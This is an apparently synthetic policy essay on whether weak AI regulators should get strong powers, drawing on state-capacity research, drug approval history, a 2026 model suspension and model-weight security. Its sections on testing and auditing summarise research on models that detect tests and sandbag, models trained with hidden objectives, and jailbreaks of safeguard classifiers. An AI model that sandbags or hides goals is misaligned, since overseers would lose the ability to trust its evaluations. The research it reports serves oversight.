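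An AI agency could end up in the same position if a law required it to evaluate every frontier model within 30 days, but its staff needed at least 60 days to evaluate one properly. Threatening the staff with a reprimand wouldn't produce a proper evaluation, and they might as well approve the model and write a thin report.

Huber and McCarty conclude that low capacity also leaves politicians with little incentive to reform the bureaucracy or the other institutions, such as courts, that policy depends on. One explanation is that each reform is useful only if the others are in place. Better courts cannot make officials do good work they are incapable of, and slightly better officials still have little reason to obey.

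This theory is a reason not to give a weak agency a demanding power, but it is an equally strong reason not to wait for a legislature to strengthen the agency. A legislature that dislikes the power could also deliberately underfund the agency. A capacity condition is meant to fix the agency's weakness, but without funding it may preserve that weakness.

The trap is probably milder for AI regulators than for the states Huber and McCarty had in mind, where the whole bureaucracy is weak. The United States, Britain and the EU have working courts and many capable agencies. Britain has also shown, with AISI, that a government can build technical capacity before granting powers. Congress has been less generous with CAISI, so a wealthy and competent country doesn't necessarily build that capacity.

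A separate argument for giving authority early, unrelated to practice, is that it may encourage an agency to invest in its capacity. Ting (2011), in *Organizational Capacity*, treats capacity as an investment that the agency makes because it is better placed than the legislature to provide it. If the capacity is general, the agency cannot direct it at a particular policy, and an agency that disagrees with the legislature may hold back because its work could serve policies it dislikes. Ting finds that the legislature may then delegate authority over policy to get the agency to invest. When the agency can target its investment at a particular policy, it keeps more of the benefit, capacity is higher, and the legislature does not delegate.

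Some of what an AI regulator needs is specific, such as tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. Much of it is general, such as good engineers and secure computers, so Ting's argument for delegation has some force. But the agency also needs resources to invest, and more authority might change how CAISSI's managers spend their small budget without making it large enough.

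More capacity does not always lead to better results. *Organizational Capacity and Project Dynamics* (Foarta and Ting, 2023) models public projects that opponents can revise, causing delays. Capable organisations deliver projects efficiently, while institutional barriers give opponents the chance to intervene. Outcomes are worst when capacity and barriers are both high or both low. Blocking an AI model differs from building a public project, but a legislature that adds engineers to an agency should still consider how appeals and procedures will affect their work.

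### Premature load bearing

Research on poor countries gives reason for caution about expecting agencies to learn by using their powers. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, ask why decades of aid have produced so little administrative capability. Part of their answer is isomorphic mimicry, in which an organisation copies the outward form of successful ones elsewhere without learning to do what they do. In the Solomon Islands, for example, an international mission provided a modern courthouse and jail costing millions of dollars. The courts used the courthouse twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

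Reformers then give these lookalike organisations overly complex tasks, too soon and too often. Pritchett and colleagues call this premature load bearing, by analogy with a structure that collapses because it is loaded too early. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock later devoted a chapter of their book *Building State Capability* to it.

The collapse comes from pressure on the staff. A difficult law may require officials to do things that lose them money, friends or promotion, and the organisation may be too weak to support those who comply. Once enough officials stop complying, the rest have little reason to continue. The organisation may then start doing something else, such as collecting bribes, and the people who profit will defend the practice. Training does not necessarily help, because officials can know exactly what the law requires and still be unable to resist the pressure.

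Some evidence for this comes from building permits. *The 'big stuck' in state capability and premature load bearing* (Pritchett, 2019) summarises work comparing the time a construction permit should take by law with the time firms say it took. In Sudan in 2014, the legal process took 270 days. Of 108 firms that had obtained a permit, 93.5% said they had waited less than 15 days, and the median wait was five days. It is much more likely that the firms had found a way round the rules than that officials had processed their permits efficiently, though some may have been.

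Among countries with weak states, those with stricter rules tend to have less compliance. In countries that score 2 or less for capability on a ten-point scale, a larger share of firms tends to get a permit within about two weeks where the legal process is 100 days longer. Pritchett finds this pattern in countries scoring below 4. He suggests that it lasts because firms would rather arrange their own exceptions than campaign for better rules, and politicians enjoy deciding who gets an exception.

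These are correlations between countries, so something else may explain both the strict rules and the evasion. AI regulation also involves a handful of very visible companies, while permit offices deal with thousands of obscure ones. An agency in Washington or Brussels also works alongside far better institutions than one in Khartoum. The habit of making private exceptions could still carry over to AI regulation. If an overloaded agency began by clearing models informally because it could not test them in time, the companies and the politicians might both come to prefer that arrangement.

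In the two-year example, premature load bearing would mean the agency learns nothing from its bad first year. If in its second year it still catches only 20% of dangerous models and blocks 30% of safe ones, starting now totals about −0.4, compared with +0.2 for the slow wait. If the overload damages the agency, the total is even lower.

Pritchett and colleagues want governments to give a weak organisation tasks that fit its current capability, rather than leave it idle until it is strong, and complain that development professionals find this unattractive. They also look favourably on aid schemes that pay a government once an outside party has verified its results, however it achieved them. A capacity condition could work the same way, for instance by requiring the agency to find flaws planted in a model. Counting its staff or reviewing its organisation chart would reward the agency for imitating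 the form of a capable one.

### A weak regulator with strong powers in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports giving a weak agency more freedom than its critics might allow. The state's pollution regulator could close factories, cut off their water or electricity, and order them to install equipment. In 2008 it issued about 75 closure orders for every 1,000 plants in the later study. But it had too few inspectors. That year it visited the average plant about 1.2 times, and it visited about 40% of the plants less often than the rules prescribed.

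Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the regulator to test whether more inspections would reduce pollution. They randomly assigned 480 plants to receive extra inspections and compared them with another 480. According to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research centre that tests anti-poverty policies, between 2009 and 2011 each treated plant was due one added inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. An engineer and a scientist carried out each visit. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which reports came from the experiment.

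The number of inspections roughly doubled, but compliance rose only slightly. In one analysis it rose about 2.5 percentage points from a base near 60%, too little to distinguish from chance. Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, a summary by the same researchers, reports that the change came from plants that would have been just over the limit and instead ended up just under it. The extra visits did not uncover more plants at five or ten times the limit. The regulator was already visiting those plants, and it rarely punished any others.

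When the regulator was free to choose which plants to inspect, half received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to pollute most could receive ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the inspections it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. This estimate comes from a simulation based on the experiment, because the researchers did not randomly assign plants to receive extra inspections chosen by the regulator. It is still good evidence about targeting, because the key measurements came from random assignment.

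The Gujarat experiment shows that poor resources are a bad reason to take away an agency's judgment about where to inspect. The regulator had probably learned which plants to watch by using its powers on earlier visits, although the researchers did not test where its knowledge came from. The experiment does not show that a weak agency should receive strong powers early, because the regulator had its powers throughout and nobody can say how it would have done without them.

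It also shows that money and activity are not the same as capacity. The regulator was judging a plant's whole year from a couple of checks lasting about thirty minutes each, so better information might have helped more than extra visits. Its penalties were so harsh that it kept them for the worst cases, which left ordinary violators with little to fear. Microeconomic Insights recommends milder and more certain penalties, and continuous monitoring. An AI agency whose only sanction was to block a model might be similarly reluctant to act on anything short of a catastrophe.

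Inspections seem to achieve more in the United States. Hanna and Oliva (2010) found in *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions* that plants there cut their air emissions by 15% on average after an inspection under the Clean Air Act. Their study was not a randomised experiment, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that the value of an inspection depends on what the inspector already knows and what the plant expects to happen next.

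Frontier AI has far fewer companies than Gujarat has factories, so choosing which company to visit matters less than it did there, but choosing which models and dangers to examine closely matters a great deal. A law that made a small agency run the same full set of tests on every new model, in order of arrival, would repeat the weakness of the random inspections. It would be better to let the staff decide where to spend their time and require them to explain their choices afterwards, so that others can check for favouritism.

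## Testing models before release

Most of the 2026 proposals begin with testing before release, which the American and British agencies already do by agreement with the companies. A government test has several steps, and an agency can be good at some and bad at others. The law must also settle what the agency may do with its findings and what happens to the model if the agency does not finish in time.

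### The steps of a test

Testers first need access to the model. A developer can give them the finished product, a version without its safeguards, or the safeguards themselves, and they can often work on the company's computers without holding the weights. The agency needs staff who know what to ask for and an agreement or legal right to insist on it. A weak agency takes what the company offers, and may test an early version that differs from the one the public gets. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised US agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help with the tests. That would help an agency short of both, but also make it depend on the company it was examining.

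Testers usually have little time before a release. Under the executive order of 2 June 2026, as S&P Global (2026) describes it, developers can choose to give the government access up to 30 days before release. Ten people working full time for 30 days would put in about 1,700 hours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company's staff, two governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking that model's safeguards. An agency with too few people may run out of time and treat an unfinished test as if it had found no problems. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, expects commercial pressure to rush any test that has to happen before a launch. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, she suggests assessing each company's most capable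 models regularly, perhaps every quarter, whether or not the company has released them.

Nobody can test for everything in a month, so the agency has to choose which dangers to look for. This takes specialists in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and intelligence about what attackers are trying to do. A weak agency looks for the dangers it already has tests for. If all its experts worked on cybersecurity, it could pass a model that helps people make a pathogen.

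The testers then try to find out what the model can do, a process called elicitation. They give it tools, rephrase the task and let it try many times. If it still fails, the model may lack the ability, the testers may have prompted it poorly, or it may have detected the test and deliberately underperformed. A test therefore shows what a model can do at least, which a weak agency mistakes for its limit. Good testers also run the same tasks on older models, because a new model adds little danger if people can already do the same things without it.

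Safeguards need to be judged separately from the underlying model. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such safeguards. Some jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, which may fall within the safety margin, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

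Testers must be skilled attackers who can also judge how much an attacker would gain from breaking a model's safeguards. A weak agency may treat its own failure to break the safeguards as proof that they are secure. It may also treat any successful jailbreak as proof that the model is dangerous. Anthropic suspects that no company can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks. If so, an agency that consistently applied this standard would ban every model.

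Finally, the agency reports its findings and someone decides how to act on them. The report has to be precise enough for the company to fix the problem and for a court to check the reasoning. Parts of it have to stay secret, because criminals could use a description of a working jailbreak. A weak agency hides its uncertainty to look authoritative, or lets a minister soften the conclusion. An agency that makes the decision itself also needs lawyers and enough independence to go against the wishes of either the company or the government.

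### What a finding can justify

In the previous section's example, 2% of models were dangerous, and a competent agency caught 60% of those but also raised the alarm over 10% of safe models. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 12 dangerous ones and 98 safe ones, so about one alarm in nine would be right.

This is good enough for advice, because a false alarm only takes up some engineers' time while the company looks at the model again. A ban based on the same evidence would stop about eight safe models for every dangerous one. Such bans might still do more good than harm on average, because the example assumed that a dangerous model does fifty times as much harm as a mistaken block. But the makers of the safe models would have good grounds for appeal, and a court would usually have to find that the particular model before it was probably not dangerous.

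A second test would help. If the agency retested every flagged model, and the errors in the two tests were unrelated, about 7 dangerous models and 10 safe ones would fail both. About 42% of the models that failed twice would then be dangerous. Having the same people repeat the same test would help much less, because they would probably repeat their mistakes. It therefore makes sense to hold a flagged model briefly while different testers check it, before blocking its release.

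Regulators cannot measure how often tests miss a dangerous model, because too few models have caused serious harm. Testers also have no agreed way to grade what they find. Anthropic says that the industry has no consensus on how to describe the severity of a jailbreak, and that governments have no agreed standard for when to act.

Anthropic has started to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much more a jailbreak lets the user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. An agency could base its response on such scores, advising the company at one level and delaying the model's release at another. But the companies would again be writing the benchmark, which is what Khan warned about in OpenAI's plan, and Anthropic's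 outline does not propose a score at which a government should stop a model.

### Levels of authority

An agency's authority over a release can take several forms, and each needs something from the agency that a weaker form does not.

| Level | What the agency needs | What a mistake can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary test | Skill, and companies that trust it | A poor finding misleads the company |
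| Mandatory test | Enough staff to test every covered model on time | Delay, or an empty formality |
| Published finding | Methods that outsiders can check, and freedom to publish | Unfair damage to a company, or false reassurance |
| Temporary hold | Quick decisions and a way to check them | Weeks without a useful model |
| Refusal | Evidence that survives an appeal, and criteria for lifting the ban | A long or permanent loss |

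The American centre works at the first level. Its agreements also allow it to assess models after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. These later assessments are useful practice because the testers can see which problems they missed.

Making the test mandatory changes an agency's work more than it seems to, because the agency can no longer turn down models when it is busy. Publishing test results takes few resources and can be powerful, since customers may avoid a model with a bad report, but an agency does not really have this power if its political superiors can silence it. A temporary hold on release suits uncertain evidence best, but it can become a refusal in practice if the agency can keep renewing it without giving reasons.

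### When the time runs out

A mandatory test needs a default rule for cases where the agency has not decided by the deadline. The rule either lets the company release the model or requires it to keep waiting.

Suppose an agency can properly test ten models a year and companies submit fifteen. If release is automatic, five models a year go out without a proper test, however strict the law sounds. The agency can enforce the testing requirement only as far as its staffing allows, and companies might learn to submit their models when the agency is busiest.

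If the companies have to wait instead, the queue grows by five models a year. After two years, ten models would be waiting, and a new one would wait about a year for its turn, which is a long time in this industry. Because the staff shortage would then delay their releases, the companies would have a reason to lobby for a larger agency or a weaker law. Meanwhile, the public would go without models that are mostly safe.

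OpenAI's plan uses automatic release, which is consistent with giving the agency only an advisory role. If the agency could block a release, whether release should be automatic would depend on how dangerous an untested model is likely to be. The agency could also be allowed to extend the deadline once, in writing and for a stated reason. This would help with an unusually hard case but not with a permanent shortage of staff.

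### Drug approval in the United States

American drug law has at different times allowed new drugs to be sold unless the regulator objected and barred them until the regulator approved. After an untested medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, Congress passed a law in 1938 requiring companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe. An application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*.

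The agency had few people to use this power. Frances Kelsey, who joined it as a medical officer in August 1960, recalled in a memoir published by the FDA that twelve or thirteen doctors were reviewing new drugs, several of them half-time. The pay was low, and some left for drug companies. On the fifty-ninth day of each application, someone checked that the agency had sent a letter if it had concerns, in case somebody "asleep at the switch" let a drug through. Kelsey understood that a drug had once got through this way.

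In September 1960, Kelsey's supervisors gave her, their newest reviewer, an application for a sleeping pill because they expected it to be easy. The drug, thalidomide, was already on sale in Europe. She thought most of the clinical reports were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies, and a chemist who read German found mistakes in the company's translations. The reviewers paused the review deadline, as they were allowed to do, by declaring the application incomplete and listing its faults. Early in 1961, Kelsey read in a medical journal that some long-term users had developed a painful nerve condition, and she asked the company for more proof of safety. That autumn, foreign health officials linked the drug to severe birth defects, which eventually affected thousands of children.

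Kelsey held thalidomide back because she recognised that the evidence was bad, although she did not yet know about the birth defects. Without her objections and those of her colleagues, the 60-day rule would have let the drug onto the American market in November 1960. The rule covered only marketing, however, and the company had distributed the drug to about 1,200 doctors and nearly 20,000 patients without telling the FDA. The agency later identified 17 affected births in the United States. An AI law that applied only to public release would similarly fail to cover systems supplied to early customers.

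In 1962 Congress reversed the default, so that companies could not sell a drug until the FDA approved it. They also had to prove that the drug was effective as well as safe, according to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012). The agency had 180 days to decide. Congress did not make this power conditional on the FDA's capacity, and the agency had to borrow some of the expertise it needed. It hired the National Academy of Sciences to review the drugs it had let through since 1938, and the Academy set up 30 panels of six experts each. The panels took three years, and the FDA was still completing the legal work in 1984. About a third of the drugs turned out to be ineffective; the earlier law had not generally required companies to show that their drugs worked.

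For two decades people argued over whether the new system was delaying useful medicines. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviews, and in return the agency accepted deadlines of six months for the most important drugs and twelve months, later ten, for the rest. The deadlines push the agency to work faster, because if it misses too many it risks losing the fees that pay its staff. But a company still cannot sell a drug before the FDA has reviewed it, even if the deadline has passed.

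A review deadline may also encourage the agency to hurry. In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs approved shortly before a deadline with other drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. They counted how many later received the FDA's most serious type of warning or left the market for safety reasons. The FDA found errors in the data, which Carpenter then corrected. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after the corrections, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had serious problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%. The corrected percentages are about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so reclassifying a few cases could change the result noticeably.

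*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) extended the work. It used the records of 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to estimate how likely a drug still under review was to be approved in each month. Once the six-month deadline applied, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, a peak that did not exist before the deadlines. For 337 drugs submitted from 1993 onwards, it also compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with the rest, allowing for differences such as the disease, the year and the company's experience. The near-deadline drugs had 3.27 times the odds of a new serious warning and 6.92 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety.

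In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute the link with safety. They say the 2012 data contain clear errors and the analysis leaves out obvious factors. Once both problems are corrected, they say, the link is neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli had responded to the earlier study as an FDA economist, so he probably knew the records well but also had an employer to defend.

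The evidence that approvals bunch before deadlines is therefore stronger than the evidence that this harms patients. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, provide some evidence of harm. They found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and that drugs approved then have significantly more adverse effects. They attribute this to officials trying to clear their backlog. None of these studies is an experiment, and drugs whose evidence is harder to assess may take longer to review and so be approved closer to deadlines. Deadlines may be worthwhile even if they cause some bad approvals, because patients get good drugs sooner. But FDA reviewers have at least six months, while the AI proposals often allow 30 days.

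### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government stopped two frontier models without using any law written for AI. Anthropic had released them on 9 June, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone. Sources told Axios that the company had been given 90 minutes to comply.

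The order was an "is informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis uncertain. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from countries including China and Russia, but applied to all foreign nationals. It is also doubtful that answering a user's question counts as exporting the model, since the user never receives the weights or code. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

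David Sacks, giving the government's account, said that the White House had asked Amodei to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei had refused. SiliconANGLE (2026) also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon raised the alarm. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that the company's researchers had used Fable 5 to get information useful for cyberattacks. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said that Anthropic had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic replied that its executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

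Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he said that this was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. His answer is hard to reconcile with Transformer's finding that CAISI's tests seemed to have little influence on the suspension. It is also unclear from his answer whether CAISI examined Amazon's evidence before the order or only afterwards.

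Anthropic said on 12 June that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Its fuller account on 30 June added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic then repeated the tasks with weaker models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in this outcome.

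Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on a fix. It trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and according to Anthropic, the centre's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment gives the original order little support because it includes the old safeguards, though strong safeguards can still have a flaw and the wording is Anthropic's.

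The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, decided that "appropriate safeguards are in place" and allowed named organisations to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed restricted. The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". No federal law required Anthropic to have the government's approval.

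### Blocking a model without a capacity condition

A capacity condition limits only the power it is attached to. Even if Congress had passed a law letting CAISI block models once it was ready, the Commerce Department could still have sent its letter before then. Export law did not require the department to show that anyone had tested the model competently. Kessler told the committee that such letters do not need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that an ordinary licence needs.

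The choice of law also made the order broader than necessary. The government was worried about one way of misusing one model, but export controls work by restricting who may receive something. An agency with the power to hold models could have ordered Anthropic to block the technique within a few days and suspended Fable 5 only if the company failed to do so. The shutdown also created security risks. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that allied governments lost access too, when many were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems.

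Four members of Congress (2026), two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. They asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, what would persuade the department to lift the order, and who would decide. A law written for AI releases could have answered the last two in advance and required the department to settle the first two before it acted. Comparing Fable 5 with other models takes little capacity. Several were publicly available, so even a small agency could have tried the reported technique on them before shutting anything down.

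The case gives some support to delaying blocking powers, because the government seems to have acted hastily on evidence that may have been weak. But it gives stronger support to the view that a government may still block models without a formal power to do so. Officials frightened by a model used existing law, which demanded less of them than most of the 2026 proposals would. For a capacity condition to be effective, a legislature would also have to limit the use of export controls to block models. It should still allow some exception for emergencies, since a universal jailbreak of a model like Mythos 5 might justify a shutdown within hours.

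The order has already affected other companies. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, and OpenAI complained that the government's reviews were not sustainable. A congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in the June executive order. That process is formally voluntary, but a company that declines it now risks an export order.

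## Access to model weights and the agency's own security

An agency can examine a frontier model without holding a copy of its weights. It can send the model questions over the internet, study its internal workings through an interface that the company controls, or send inspectors to the company's offices. Deeper access generally lets inspectors learn more, but it also gives a thief or a dishonest inspector more to take. A copy on the agency's own computers carries the greatest risk, because nobody can take back a stolen model.

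### Levels of access

With black-box access, an inspector sends requests to the model and reads its answers, much as a customer would. Most current third-party evaluations work this way, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Queries can reveal dangerous abilities and working jailbreaks. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this much access, because the answers come from the actual system under review.

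A thief who stole an inspector's login could use an unreleased model until somebody noticed, or train an imitation on its answers. In April, Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported a similar case at Anthropic, where a group of outsiders had been using Mythos Preview, a model the company had restricted to selected users. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used leaked information to help guess the model's location. It reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks.

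A version without safeguards also shows what the model can do but would normally refuse. The inspector still sees only answers, but the login is more useful to a criminal. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a malicious evaluator could use such a version to help with a cyberattack.

The next level of access lets the agency read the model's activations and fine-tune it. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a request, and they can contain information that never appears in the answer. Fine-tuning means training the model further on new examples, which can restore abilities the company trained it to suppress. An interface can allow both while the weights stay on the company's servers.

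The inspector may learn trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal details of its size and design. Some combinations of internal data might let a thief reconstruct the weights. The company therefore needs a way to object to particular requests, and someone has to rule on its objections.

Inspectors on the developer's premises can examine more than the model itself, including source code, training data, internal test records and the defences that protect the weights. They can question staff and check that the model they are testing is the one the developer plans to release. The developer could share some of this remotely, but it would then choose what to send. Inspectors can also work directly with the weights on a machine that never leaves the building.

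Inspectors will still leave with whatever they remember. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some of the techniques behind AI systems can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A corrupt inspector could also tell an outsider how the building's security works.

An agency with its own copy could test the model for as long as it liked without the company's cooperation, and could use classified test questions without showing them to the company. But inspectors with full access on the company's premises could learn almost as much about the model. Anyone who stole the agency's copy would get the finished product for a tiny fraction of what it cost to make. RAND (2024) cited a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, while running such a model cost less than a cent for roughly a thousand words.

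### Whether deeper access finds more

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the early case for letting auditors examine a model's internal workings as well as its outputs. Testers can't try every possible request, so they have to guess which ones matter. A company that knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

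Casper and colleagues give the example of an inspector who wants to know whether a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. Without access to the model's internals, the inspector can only collect conversations in which it did or did not adapt. Finding no trace of a user's politics in the model's activations would be much stronger evidence that it could not adapt to them. However, they relied mostly on research into individual techniques and had few whole audits to compare.

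Researchers have since run such comparisons. In a 2025 trial, four teams searched for an objective that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. A United Nations University summary reports that the team limited to remote queries failed to identify it. That team also lacked the training data, so the trial cannot show how much access to the model's internals helped.

Britain's AISI and two partners tested whether auditors could catch sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless a request contained a password. A second team spent 160 person-hours questioning the models and studying their activations. It caught one of the two sandbagging models but wrongly accused all three harmless ones.

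The auditors then got 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer was enough to bring out the full ability of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. These errors matter less to a regulator, which mainly needs to know what a model can do and only secondarily whether it was sandbagging. Five models are a small sample, though, and a model trained to respond to a password may be easier to unlock than one that hides its abilities without having been trained to.

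Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, provide evidence on the other side. They trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and had an AI agent investigate each one with different tools. The agent identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. Its best tool, which did not examine the model's internals, raised the rate to 58% by using a second AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue.

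Tools that examined the models' internals raised average success from about 40% to 47% on the easiest group of models, but did little or nothing for harder ones. One tool meant to make the models more honest cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. The investigating agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a more skilled investigator might have made better use of the internals. An agency with few specialists could easily have the same trouble using them.

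The evidence is therefore strongest for fine-tuning, while the value of reading activations depends heavily on the model and the investigator. Neither requires the agency to take a copy of the weights. With the right interface, the agency could run every test in Casper and colleagues' list that works on the model itself, and would be prevented only from copying the model.

### Security levels for weights

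RAND's 2024 scale classifies a developer's defences by the attackers they should stop. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Good industry practice and outside security reviews |
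| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Software that makes the weights hard to copy; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight layers |

RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The scale is therefore a rough guide, and a rating does not give a known probability of theft.

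*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since set out more detailed draft requirements for the highest level. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years and up to $1 billion, more than 60 times the American centre's annual budget. The design puts the weights in a sealed part of a network that has no outside connections. Anyone who needs direct access to the weights, including researchers studying the model's internals, has to work inside that part. A physical limit on outgoing data would prevent a thief from sending the weights out even if other defences failed.

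The draft is meant to make this possible by 2028 or 2029. Companies would have to start early, because secure buildings and chips take years to plan. Current chips can encrypt data while they process it, a technique called confidential computing, but Thiergart and colleagues find this protection inadequate. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, still rely on the computer's main processor for some of it, and the makers of such chips do not claim to stop an attacker who can physically tamper with the hardware. Private background checks may also be too weak to keep out foreign agents.

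A government agency could have some advantages in protecting model weights, since states already run security clearance systems and guarded facilities, but a testing centre in a civilian ministry may have neither.

The IAPS think-tank paper *After Mythos* judges that most frontier developers are also vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what to work on. The answers ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-resistant device for holding weights eighth. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for a company that sells AI security services, but the ranking fits what Thiergart and colleagues found missing.

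### Breaches at public agencies

Public agencies have repeatedly lost sensitive data to intruders they did not notice for months. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, announced that intruders had taken background-check files on 21.5 million people and the fingerprints of 5.6 million. Congressional investigators later dated the break-in to May 2014, the same month the agency expelled a different intruder and thought its network was clean. The agency discovered the break-in about eleven months later. Its inspector general had been reporting weak security for years.

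Hackers stole unpublished company results from the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) filing system in 2016. They had access from about May to October, and traders used the results to make at least $4.1 million, according to the SEC's 2019 complaint. The SEC fixed the security flaw in 2016 but did not realise until August 2017 that the theft might have led to illegal trading.

In February 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, discovered an intruder in its email. Bloomberg reported that the intruder had been reading officials' messages since mid-2023 and had access to about 150,000 of them. Some contained highly sensitive information about the condition of banks. JPMorgan Chase and BNY then reportedly sent the office less information electronically. Developers might be just as reluctant to share information with an AI agency that suffered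 a similar breach.

These failures show that an agency can wrongly believe its systems are secure. They are well-known cases among a great many agencies that hold secrets, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such breaches happen. Giving the job to a spy agency would not remove the risk, since even the NSA lost hacking tools that an anonymous group began publishing in 2016.

The intruders took documents and messages, which are much smaller than a frontier model's weights. RAND notes that weights can fill terabytes, which makes their theft easier to detect. But an intruder who went unnoticed for twenty months could remove a terabyte by taking about 1.7 gigabytes, roughly the size of a film, each day. The size of the weights protects them only if the agency limits or monitors what leaves its network.

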